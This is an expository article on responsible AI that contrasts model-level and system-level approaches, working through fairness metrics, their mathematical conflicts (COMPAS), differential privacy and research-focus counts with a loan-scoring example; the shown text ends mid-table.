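# Model-level and system-level approaches to responsible AI

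## What "responsible AI", "model" and "system" mean

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence in line with ethical principles, with people accountable for the results. Examples include a bank checking its credit software for bias against women and a hospital appointing someone to investigate when its diagnostic software goes wrong. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define it more hopefully as the ethical development of AI systems to benefit humans, society and the environment.

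Work on responsible AI follows two main approaches. The model-level approach focuses on measuring and correcting properties such as fairness or privacy in the model, the trained component that turns an input into an output such as a score or a text. The system-level approach covers everything through which the model has effects, including data, software, users, firms and rules. The disagreement between them is partly about words, because writers use "system" and "responsible" in several senses and do not always notice.

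### The principles and their limits

Responsible AI took its present shape from the lists of ethical principles that companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaign groups began to publish in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for such documents until April 2019 and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country was represented in its own right. The reviewers identified eleven principles across the documents.

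| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | protection of personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, the common good |
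| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document. The five most common appeared in more than half, and beneficence was two documents short of that. Other collections are larger. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 documents from 25 countries, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200.

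These counts show only that a document mentions transparency, not what its writers wanted. Some wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they use data or what the software cannot do. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines diverged on what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to carry it out. The recommendations also conflict. Removing bias from a model may require larger and more diverse datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data, and the guidelines did not make clear which principle should take priority.

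An engineer told to "be fair" still has most of the work to do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes that work as translating high-level principles into mid-level norms, and those norms into low-level requirements. Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones without facts about the technology and where people will use it, so each step needs its own justification, and people who agree on a principle may still disagree about what it requires. For example, a team building a lending model may agree that fairness means equal treatment of men and women, but it must then choose whether to delete the applicant's sex from the data, equalise approval rates, or equalise them only among people who would have repaid. These choices can produce different models, and the principle of fairness alone does not determine which one to use. Mittelstadt calls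 fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting versions of them.

Medicine also relies on a short list of abstract principles, and they do guide practice there. Mittelstadt argues that this is because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. They also inherit centuries of professional norms, and ethics committees and licensing boards turn principles into rules and punish breaches. AI developers had little of this when he wrote. The legal contrast has since weakened, because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding obligations on firms. A team with legal obligations still has to work out what they require in practice, though. Lu and colleagues see merit in general principles, which stay valid as technology changes and leave room for context. But they think that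 without practical guidance, practitioners have "nothing much beyond truisms".

### Where the model ends

In present-day machine learning, a model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture needed to compute with them. This definition comes from *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers were assigning duties to makers of "models" and "systems" without clearly distinguishing the two, so Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic records and read more than 80 official and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of AI system and related terms, but only 43 of AI model.

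Older definitions treat a model as a representation of something. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, process or other entity. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording many regulators have adapted, described a model as a representation of the AI system's environment. By 2024 it instead described a model as "a core component of an AI system" that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Sun and colleagues reasonably argue that the newer sense fits current usage better, because fine-tuning a language model to be polite makes it a less accurate representation of the text it learned from, yet people still consider it just as much a model.

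The OECD's 2024 wording defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Union's definition is nearly the same, while ISO's begins with "an engineered system". Under *Recital 97* of the EU's AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system itself only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore counts AI agents (loosely, programs that carry out tasks with some independence) as systems, because they typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

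Under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, a chatbot's parameters belong to the model. The standing instructions that a developer stores with the product belong to the system, as does a database from which the chatbot fetches documents. The user's question belongs to neither because it only passes through.

The boundary between model and system has practical consequences. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, although the data may already have been embedded in the model.

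### Three widths of "system"

The smallest AI system is a model with an interface. What else belongs to the system is less settled. According to the OECD's 2019 text, an AI system needs an actuator, the part that acts on the world. Sun and colleagues observe that, on a strict reading, a program that produces a credit score is not an AI system by itself, because a bank employee approves or refuses the loan. The OECD's accompanying diagram allowed for human actuators, which would make the employee part of the system.

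Suppose a lender buys a loan-scoring tool from a software firm. The model takes thirty facts about an applicant and returns a number from 0 to 100 that estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The "system" around the model could be defined in three ways, which differ in how much they include.

At the software width, the system includes the online form, the link to a credit bureau, the code that fills in missing values, the cut-off that flags scores below 60, and the screen on which a loan officer reads the result. Faults in these parts can harm people even if the model is excellent. If the form stores monthly income in the field for annual income, a model that is working correctly will score a well-paid applicant as a poor one.

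At the organisation width, the system also includes people and procedures, such as the officers and their training, the managers who set targets, the contract with the software firm, and the process for appealing a refusal. Lu and colleagues distinguish the user of an AI product, such as a loan officer, from the person it affects, such as a loan applicant. Both are part of the system at this width, although the applicant may never see the score. Two officers can also respond differently to the same score of 58, since one may phone to ask about a missing payslip while the other refuses the loan at once.

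The society level covers the effects on everyone else. If several lenders buy the same tool, a person it underrates may be unable to get a loan anywhere. A district with many refusals may see fewer new businesses. Some effects also feed back into the model, because next year's repayment records will cover only people who received loans.

Researchers use "AI system" to mean very different things. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, uses it for little more than a model that is ready to go into a product, possibly with fine-tuning and filters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a whole deployed arrangement, including data pipelines, interfaces, procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". A finding about an AI system in one sense does not necessarily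 apply to an AI system in the other.

Despite the narrow wording, Weidinger and colleagues propose evaluating AI in three layers: the capabilities of the technical parts, people's interaction with them, and their impact on wider systems such as the economy. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output, and whether public trust suffers depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) still presents the framework this way.

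The organisation-level definition of "system" is the most useful for questions of responsibility. It defines an AI system as the model together with the data, software, interfaces, people and procedures through which it has effects, and treats society as what the system acts on. This definition is broader than the legal one, but an investigator could still establish what falls inside the system. It also makes almost every AI system a sociotechnical system, one whose behaviour depends on people and institutions as well as on technology.

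### Two senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" can describe conduct, as in "responsible driving", or identify who must answer for something, as in "the driver was responsible". Guidelines on AI mix the two senses. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Those that named someone responsible named very different parties, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry", and they differed on whether an AI could be accountable in the way a human is. The OECD deliberately left liability and responsibility out of its definition of an AI system, so that definition does not clarify the term.

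Australia's eight ethics principles illustrate the difference between the two senses, acceptable behaviour and answerability. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, treat five of the principles as software qualities to be designed in and checked like other quality requirements: well-being, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. They treat the other three as matters of governance: transparency and explainability, contestability (people can challenge a decision) and accountability (those in charge of each phase are identifiable and answer for outcomes). This split roughly follows the distinction between the two senses, though explainability is partly a technical quality too.

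Whether the loan tool behaves acceptably is separate from whether anyone answers for it. Suppose its scores are accurate and treat comparable applicants alike, but the credit bureau confuses one applicant with a namesake who has defaulted. When she complains, the officer blames the score, the lender blames the software firm, and the firm replies that its contract makes the lender responsible for data. The tool behaves acceptably in general, but nobody answers for it. Now suppose the lender has appointed a director who must explain any decision within ten days and can reverse it and pay compensation. The director answers for the tool, but it still goes on underrating sound applicants from one district for two years because few of them complain. Answerability should improve behaviour over time, since someone who has to compensate people for errors has a reason to look for them, but it is no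 substitute for checking the behaviour itself.

### The two approaches at their strongest

Both approaches deal with systems that change over time, and people usually describe this change as a life cycle. Someone formulates a problem and sets requirements. A team then collects and cleans data, trains a model and evaluates it. An organisation deploys the system, monitors it, keeps logs, and uses what it learns in the next version. Kroll and colleagues list similar stages but decline to tie their analysis to any fixed list, which is sensible because real projects return to earlier stages. The lender, for example, might discover only during monitoring that it never specified in its requirements whether "repaid" includes loans repaid late.

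The first argument for the model-level approach is that some ethical properties, including fairness and privacy, can be defined mathematically, which makes it possible to measure a model, compare it with another and sometimes prove a guarantee. According to Zhu and colleagues, developers can then alter the data before training, put ethical constraints into the learning process, adjust the finished model, or correct its results. Much of this can happen before anyone has applied to the organization using the model. The same methods can also be used in different fields. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the approach but describes this appeal well: a better algorithm for sorting cases into two classes appears to serve lending, hiring and criminal justice alike, and engineers learn early to value code that others can reuse. General-purpose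 models strengthen the argument, because thousands of products may contain the same model, and a correction to it can reach them all. A defender of the approach can add that a lender cannot treat applicants fairly through procedures alone if the score its officers read is skewed.

On the system-level view, this work measures the wrong thing. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice belong to social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice, and that calling a tool fair apart from its setting is a category error. Their example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. The developer may guarantee that certain thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit, but that guarantee may not hold for the court's actual decisions, because judges decide who goes to jail and follow such scores only some of the time.

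Kroll and colleagues reach a similar position from the study of industrial disasters. They accept that good models are necessary, but they see safety as an emergent property, which comes from how parts interact and cannot be determined by examining any single part. Accidents can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification. The loan tool could fail this way if the software firm sets the cut-off at 60, assuming that officers will review borderline cases by hand, while the lender assumes that the software now settles those cases and moves its reviewers to other work. The model would score as designed and the officers would follow their instructions, but an applicant who scored 59 would be refused without anyone considering the case.

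## Principles that can be written as mathematics

An ethical principle is tractable if someone can write it as a formula over data, compute the formula on a stored file, and change the model until the result improves. For example, an analyst can check the loan tool described earlier using a file that records what the tool recommended for each past applicant, whether the applicant repaid, and which group the applicant belongs to. Researchers can also compare results between papers because the formula stays the same from one file to the next.

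*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives fairness an exact mathematical form. It calls a fairness measure "oblivious" if the measure depends only on how often each combination of prediction, true outcome and protected attribute (such as sex or race) occurs. If each of these can take two values, there are eight combinations, and an analyst who has their frequencies doesn't need to see the model's code or inputs. This suits outside auditors, since firms often keep both secret. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can call for different intuitive judgements of fairness and still produce identical frequencies, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

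Some definitions of fairness therefore easily meet the test of tractability. Privacy meets it in a modified form. Its best-known formula describes the procedure that trains a model, so someone has to prove that it holds rather than compute it from a file.

Dignity mostly cannot be written as mathematics. A developer can count the insults in a chatbot's output, which is a defensible measure of one aspect of dignity. But an applicant may also find it degrading that no human read her letter, and none of the three columns records that. Fairness is easier to formalize because several versions of it compare rates between groups, and rates are easy to compute. Dignity is not the vaguer concept, since Mittelstadt counts both as essentially contested.

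Contestability also cannot be written as mathematics, but for a different reason. A lender can count appeals and reversals, but a low number of appeals may mean that the tool makes few mistakes or that nobody knows how to complain. The textbook chapter *Fairness* adds that automated decisions can be harder to appeal because the software seems objective. A model that gives clear reasons would help an applicant contest a refusal, but the applicant also needs an official with the authority to overturn it, which retraining the model cannot provide.

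### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric compares a model's outputs or errors between groups. Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the group. Three metrics dominate the debate:

- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
- **Equalised odds** requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0.
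- **Predictive parity** requires that equal shares of the approved applicants repay: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

Equalised odds reflects the interests of an applicant who would repay and wants the same chance of approval as anyone else who would. Predictive parity is closer to the lender's concern that approved applicants should be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Demographic parity does not take repayment into account. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

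Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay (its true positive rate) and 20% of those who would default (its false positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 16 |
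| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved who repay (precision) | 80% | 50% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Predictive parity fails, because 80% of the approved applicants in group A repay and only 50% of those in group B do. Demographic parity also fails, with approval rates of 50% and 32%. The lower rate is 64% of the higher one, so an American employer with these selection rates would fall short of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in employment law that this figure should be at least 80%.

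Group B contains more people who would default, so the same 20% error rate lets through 16 of them instead of 10. The difference doesn't come from a hidden fault in the model.

Researchers usually reduce such comparisons to a single number they can report beside accuracy. *FairBalance* (2021) uses two metrics. Average odds difference averages the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rate alone. Equalised odds holds only when both are zero, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

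The metrics also require different data. Approval rates are available as soon as the lender makes its decisions, but repayment takes years to observe. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a lender may never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The table above assumes knowledge about half the applicants that no real lender has.

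### Why the metrics conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the general form of the clash in the example from one identity. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group that would repay), FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of repayers whom the model refuses) and PPV the positive predictive value, also called precision.

In a group of N people the model approves N × p × (1 − FNR) repayers and N × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. By the definition of precision, the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Equating the two ratios and solving for FPR gives:

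FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2, the false positive rate in each group. If a regulator demands the same precision and false negative rate in both groups, the last two factors are equal across groups. Since p/(1 − p) still differs, the false positive rates must also differ.

The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal or when the model approves no defaulters, but few lenders can count on either condition. A model that approves no defaulters, such as a perfect predictor, has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. The only other exception is a model that never approves a repayer.

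Demographic parity is harder still to reconcile with equalised odds. When equalised odds holds, the approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times the gap between the true and false positive rates, which in the example is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. With unequal base rates, a model can satisfy both criteria only if it approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless. Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, but repayers in the two groups are then approved at different rates. If the lender approved 20 people from each group and 16 in each group repaid, it would be approving 80% of the repayers in group B and 32% of those in group A.

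Chouldechova's identity explained a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cut-off with equal precision for both groups, their error rates had to differ in some way.

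The identity implies that, with equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

Mathematics cannot determine whether to use ProPublica's criterion or Northpointe's. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) criticizes researchers for treating such contradictions as technical flaws in the metrics, when each metric may be a valid statement of a different ethical principle.

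### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the procedure that turns a dataset into a published statistic or a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

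P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, so the result reveals little about whether that person was in the data. The number ε (epsilon) limits the size of the change. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of a result by about 11%. At ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000, which makes the formal guarantee very weak.

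To publish the number of its customers who defaulted under differential privacy, a bank adds random noise to the count. One customer changes the count by at most one, so the noise has a typical size of 1/ε, or about ten customers at ε = 0.1. To train a model privately, engineers usually limit how far any single record can move the parameters at each step, then add noise to the combined update. They normally rely on a slightly weaker definition that adds a small allowance to the bound. Few ethical principles have a guarantee this strong. It holds whatever else an attacker knows, and when a firm publishes several results from the same data, the values of ε add up to a limit on the total leakage.

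Differential privacy guarantees much less than most people mean by privacy. If a model learns that customers of certain shops default more often, it will give a lower score to a new applicant who shops there, whether or not her own record was in the training data. Differential privacy permits this by design, because its purpose is to let models learn general patterns. The guarantee also does not depend on consent or on the security of the original data. It would still hold for a model trained with a very small ε if the firm had collected the records without permission and later lost the file to a thief. It does not cover what users type into the finished product.

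Differential privacy also protects one record at a time, so it may protect a person less well when information about her is spread over many records, as when friends mention her in their messages. Noise large enough to hide one individual obscures the pattern of a small group more than that of a large one, so stronger privacy can mean less accurate predictions for a minority. The formula does not determine ε, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and for whom.

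### Corrections before, during and after training

Once a team has chosen a metric, it can intervene at three stages. The simplest step before training is to delete the protected attribute. This seldom works alone because other facts reveal the attribute, as an address may indicate race. Teams can also delete such proxies, give more weight to records from an underrepresented group, or collect more of those records. The chapter *Fairness* says data collection is often the most effective stage for intervention, since a model's higher error rate for one group frequently comes from having too few or worse examples of that group.

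During training, a learning algorithm usually searches for the parameters that minimise prediction error. A team can add a constraint that limits the search to, for example, models whose false positive rates differ between groups by less than two percentage points. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) tests a classifier trained this way, under equalised-odds constraints. The method works best with metrics that are easy to optimise, which can distort the choice of metric. Schwöbel and Remmers observe that a formula may suit an algorithm because it is differentiable (smooth enough for the algorithm to improve it in small steps), but that this is not an ethical reason to prefer it.

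After training, a team can change a model's decisions without changing the model itself, by setting a different cut-off for each group or reversing some decisions at random. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no model and two groups, the best such changes for reaching equalised odds can be found by solving a small optimisation problem with four unknowns. The correction requires only the original prediction and the person's group, so a firm can apply it to a model it cannot retrain. They add that a lender using this scheme bears more of the cost of inaccurate predictions, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

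The worked example shows how a crude correction of this kind can lower precision. To reach demographic parity by raising group B's approvals from 32 to 50, the lender must approve 18 of the 68 people it had refused, and only four of those 68 would repay. If it picks the 18 at random, it gains about one repayer and 17 defaulters, and precision in group B falls from 50% to 34%. A lower cut-off for group B would do better than random selection if the score still separates good risks from bad among the 68. Random selection can also give different answers to two applicants with identical files.

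American lenders mostly avoid corrections that use group membership. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. The law forbids basing a credit decision on race, and many firms take this to mean that demographic data should not be used to build a model. A separate compliance team often holds those data and does the testing. One engineer described modellers who learned that they had to change a model but did not know how, because they could not see the analysis.

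### What the formal work has achieved

A good average can hide a bad result for one group, and researchers have repeatedly used group metrics to find such results. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies named in the first audit had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This was not a controlled experiment, and the named firms might have improved anyway, but the contrast is what one would expect if publicity had pushed them to improve.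 The audit had to measure an error rate for each group before it had anything to publicise.

Much recent work on credit looks for models that are just as accurate but produce less unequal outcomes, partly for legal reasons. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a lender whose neutral-looking policy produces unequal outcomes can defend it as a business necessity, and a plaintiff can respond with an alternative that serves the business as well with less disparity. Training involves random choices, so repeating it yields models with similar accuracy but different approval gaps. Laufer and colleagues retrained one type of model up to 100 times on a standard dataset and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate data. Training more versions reduced the average gap for people the models had never seen, without making the models less useful.

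Laufer and colleagues also calculate how useful a model must be before equalizing approval rates necessarily makes it less useful. Usefulness here is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, over both groups together. In the worked example, a perfect model scores 1, the best possible model with equal approval rates scores 0.77 by their formula, and the actual model scores 0.60. So the lender cannot claim that it must mathematically trade usefulness for parity, because some rule exists that is at least as useful and has no approval gap. The lender may not be able to find that rule, however, because the calculation assumes it already knows who will repay. They conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm cannot be defined by numbers alone. A plaintiff could always construct an absurd rule that fits past data perfectly, so a court has to judge whether an alternative would plausibly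 work on new applicants.

A lender also needs to know when it may stop searching. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a rule based on an upper limit on the expected gain from training one more model. They calculate this limit by multiplying the highest probability that the next model will beat the best so far by the most it could improve on it. After 100 models, their simplest formula puts that probability at no more than about 7%, with 95% confidence. If the smallest gap so far is ten percentage points, one more model will therefore reduce it by less than one point on average. In their tests on public datasets, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

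Lenders' own searches are usually more modest. Most people Black and colleagues interviewed described removing one input at a time and retraining, though a few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1–2%. The legal pressure has also eased. According to NCLC, a US consumer-law organisation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact under a federal rule in force since 21 July 2026. However, Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering it.

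It is unclear how many of the fairness improvements reported in research papers are real. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data and checked how often they agreed about each defendant. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the models split about evenly. Once the researchers accounted for this arbitrariness, predictions on most standard fairness datasets were close to fair without any correction. A method that appears to remove a gap between groups from one trained model may therefore have removed noise.

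This complicates the search for less discriminatory models, which relies on the same variation. Cooper and colleagues argue that choosing among equally accurate models only moves the arbitrariness to the choice of model. They prefer to combine many models and withhold a prediction when the models disagree. That seems right for the borderline applicant, who may otherwise be refused because of a random number. The search can still be useful, because a smaller gap on new data benefits the disadvantaged group, but a lender that reports a smaller gap should show that the gap remains smaller after retraining.

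### Whether a metric measures what its name suggests

Even a stable improvement in a metric may not be an improvement in what the metric is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as teacher effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly, and the formula used to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful measurements of the construct. The paper divides it into seven aspects. Some concern meaning, such as whether the formula covers all relevant parts of the construct and whether its results agree with other sound measurements. Another, consequential validity, concerns how using the numbers affects people.

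One example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Many models selected these patients by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even a perfect predictor of cost, which would satisfy equalised odds with cost as the label, would have left out the same people.

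COMPAS has a similar weakness because its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Chouldechova's identity still holds for those figures, but they are base rates of arrest, and nobody knows the base rates of crime.

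Jacobs and Wallach apply the same criticism to fairness. Metrics that compare rates appeal to computer scientists because they are quantitative and don't require looking at anything outside the software. For the same reason, they leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers discuss, including whether the procedure was just and whether the decision helps repair past injustice. Schwöbel and Remmers, drawing on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, describe a bank that lends only to wealthy people. Its decisions could be highly accurate, with nearly all its loans repaid, but people from poorer families would never get the loan that might have made them better off.

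The reply to this criticism is that writing down a metric exposes its assumptions. A loan officer who relies on a feeling for good applicants also makes assumptions, but nobody can test that feeling on a thousand files to see whom it disadvantages. When a hospital's model explicitly equates need with cost, critics can challenge that assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by measuring the health of patients with the same predicted cost, among whom the Black patients were sicker. Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this reply, since they recommend stating and testing assumptions rather than abandoning measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework beyond fairness, to language models that act as judges.

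The reply is persuasive, but it assumes that critics can see and understand the formula. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the full mathematics of COMPAS is not readily available. They also argue that the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about values, and that framing it in terms of error rates and precision hid the choice between values from the people with the most at stake. Many American school districts used scores computed from pupils' test results to decide whether teachers kept their jobs. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an obviously implausible swing. Yet teachers often had no way to contest a decision based on such a score.

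## How far research concentrates on a few principles, and why

Researchers who prefer mathematical methods may neglect ethical principles that cannot be expressed in formulas. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) complain that most AI researchers look for algorithmic solutions, which mainly serve a small subset of principles, such as privacy and fairness, that allow mathematical definitions and theoretical guarantees. Their later catalogue of responsible AI practices repeats the claim and calls these principles "mathematics-amenable".

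The claim covers both which principles researchers study and which part of the AI system they examine. A study can address a popular principle without examining a model, for example by interviewing loan officers about how they treat applicants.

Neither publication backs the claim with a count. For the catalogue, Lu and colleagues collected 205 academic items and 69 from industry and government, leaving out every paper that dealt only with algorithm-level techniques. That was reasonable because they were looking for other kinds of practice, but it means their collection can't show how common algorithm-only papers are. The 2022 roadmap draws on 159 studies, but its introduction gives no figures for the claim.

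### What the counts show

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues counted the published ways to measure whether an AI system follows any of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics guidelines. They searched two large databases of computing research, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, for peer-reviewed papers that proposed such measures, then followed citations and asked three experts for suggestions. They read 593 papers in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded the principle it addressed and the part of the system it examined.

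| Principle | Guidelines that mention it (of 84) | Measures (of 791) | What most of the measures examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 | 367 (46.4%) | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 73 | 167 (21.1%) | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 47 | 112 (14.2%) | Data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 28 | 84 (10.6%) | User's interaction with the output (96.4%) |
| The other seven together | 6 to 60 each | 79 (10.0%) | User's interaction with the output (62.0%) |

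A few measures serve more than one principle, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. How common a principle is in the guidelines does not explain its rank. Responsibility and non-maleficence are each more than twice as common in the guidelines as trust, but those two and five other principles have 79 measures combined, while trust alone has 84.

Across all the principles, 57.3% of the 791 measures examine the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the user's interaction with the output, and 16.2% the data. Few examine the full system. Most of those that do, 15 in all, concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption, so there must be fewer than 30 full-system measures.

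These figures support Lu and colleagues on fairness, but the other favoured principles fit their description less well. Most privacy measures examine data, and nearly all trust measures concern how people respond to an output. Researchers can measure that response by asking users how much they trust the output, but a questionnaire offers no theoretical guarantee. The four leading principles are alike in that researchers have found something about each to measure, with or without such a guarantee.

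The count also has limits. It records how many different measures exist, not how much work researchers do. Fairness has many rival definitions, and each one adds to its total. If everyone agreed on a single definition, the share for fairness would fall even if the amount of research stayed the same. A search for proposed measures also favours topics that can be measured, and would miss a legal analysis of who should compensate a wrongly refused applicant. The database search stopped at August 2023. Neither ACM nor IEEE publishes the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, although following citations probably recovered some of those papers.

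*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT, the main interdisciplinary conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Fairness featured in 69% of them, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. All three principles are in the conference's name, so the name alone doesn't explain why fairness leads. Most of the fairness papers concerned unequal outcomes between groups, and few examined whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation.

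Accountability was already becoming more common in each of those four years, and papers from law, ethics and the social sciences were increasing. Laufer and colleagues also asked 918 people connected with the conference which other values it should address. The 36 who answered mentioned dignity, solidarity and sustainability, among others, and Rismani and colleagues later placed these three among the principles with few measures. Because the group was small and self-selected, its answers show only that some insiders saw a gap in the values the conference addressed.

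Research on fairness is itself uneven. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gathered about 1,000 fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that some 300 dealt with a concrete cause of unfairness at a particular stage of building or using a model. Most of this work concerned statistical modelling, and much of it proposed corrections. They found very little on whether to use a model at all, and no technique for correcting biases that arise from people's part in the final decision. In the loan example, researchers have many ways to adjust the score but almost none to deal with an officer who phones some applicants about a missing payslip and refuses others for the same reason.

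### Safety research and the focus on models

Fairness does not rank first in every count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses keywords to find responsible AI papers at six conferences, including FAccT and the three large ones whose papers ACM and IEEE do not publish. The number of these papers rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025.

| Subtopic | Papers in 2025 | Growth since 2024 |
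|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 | 23% |
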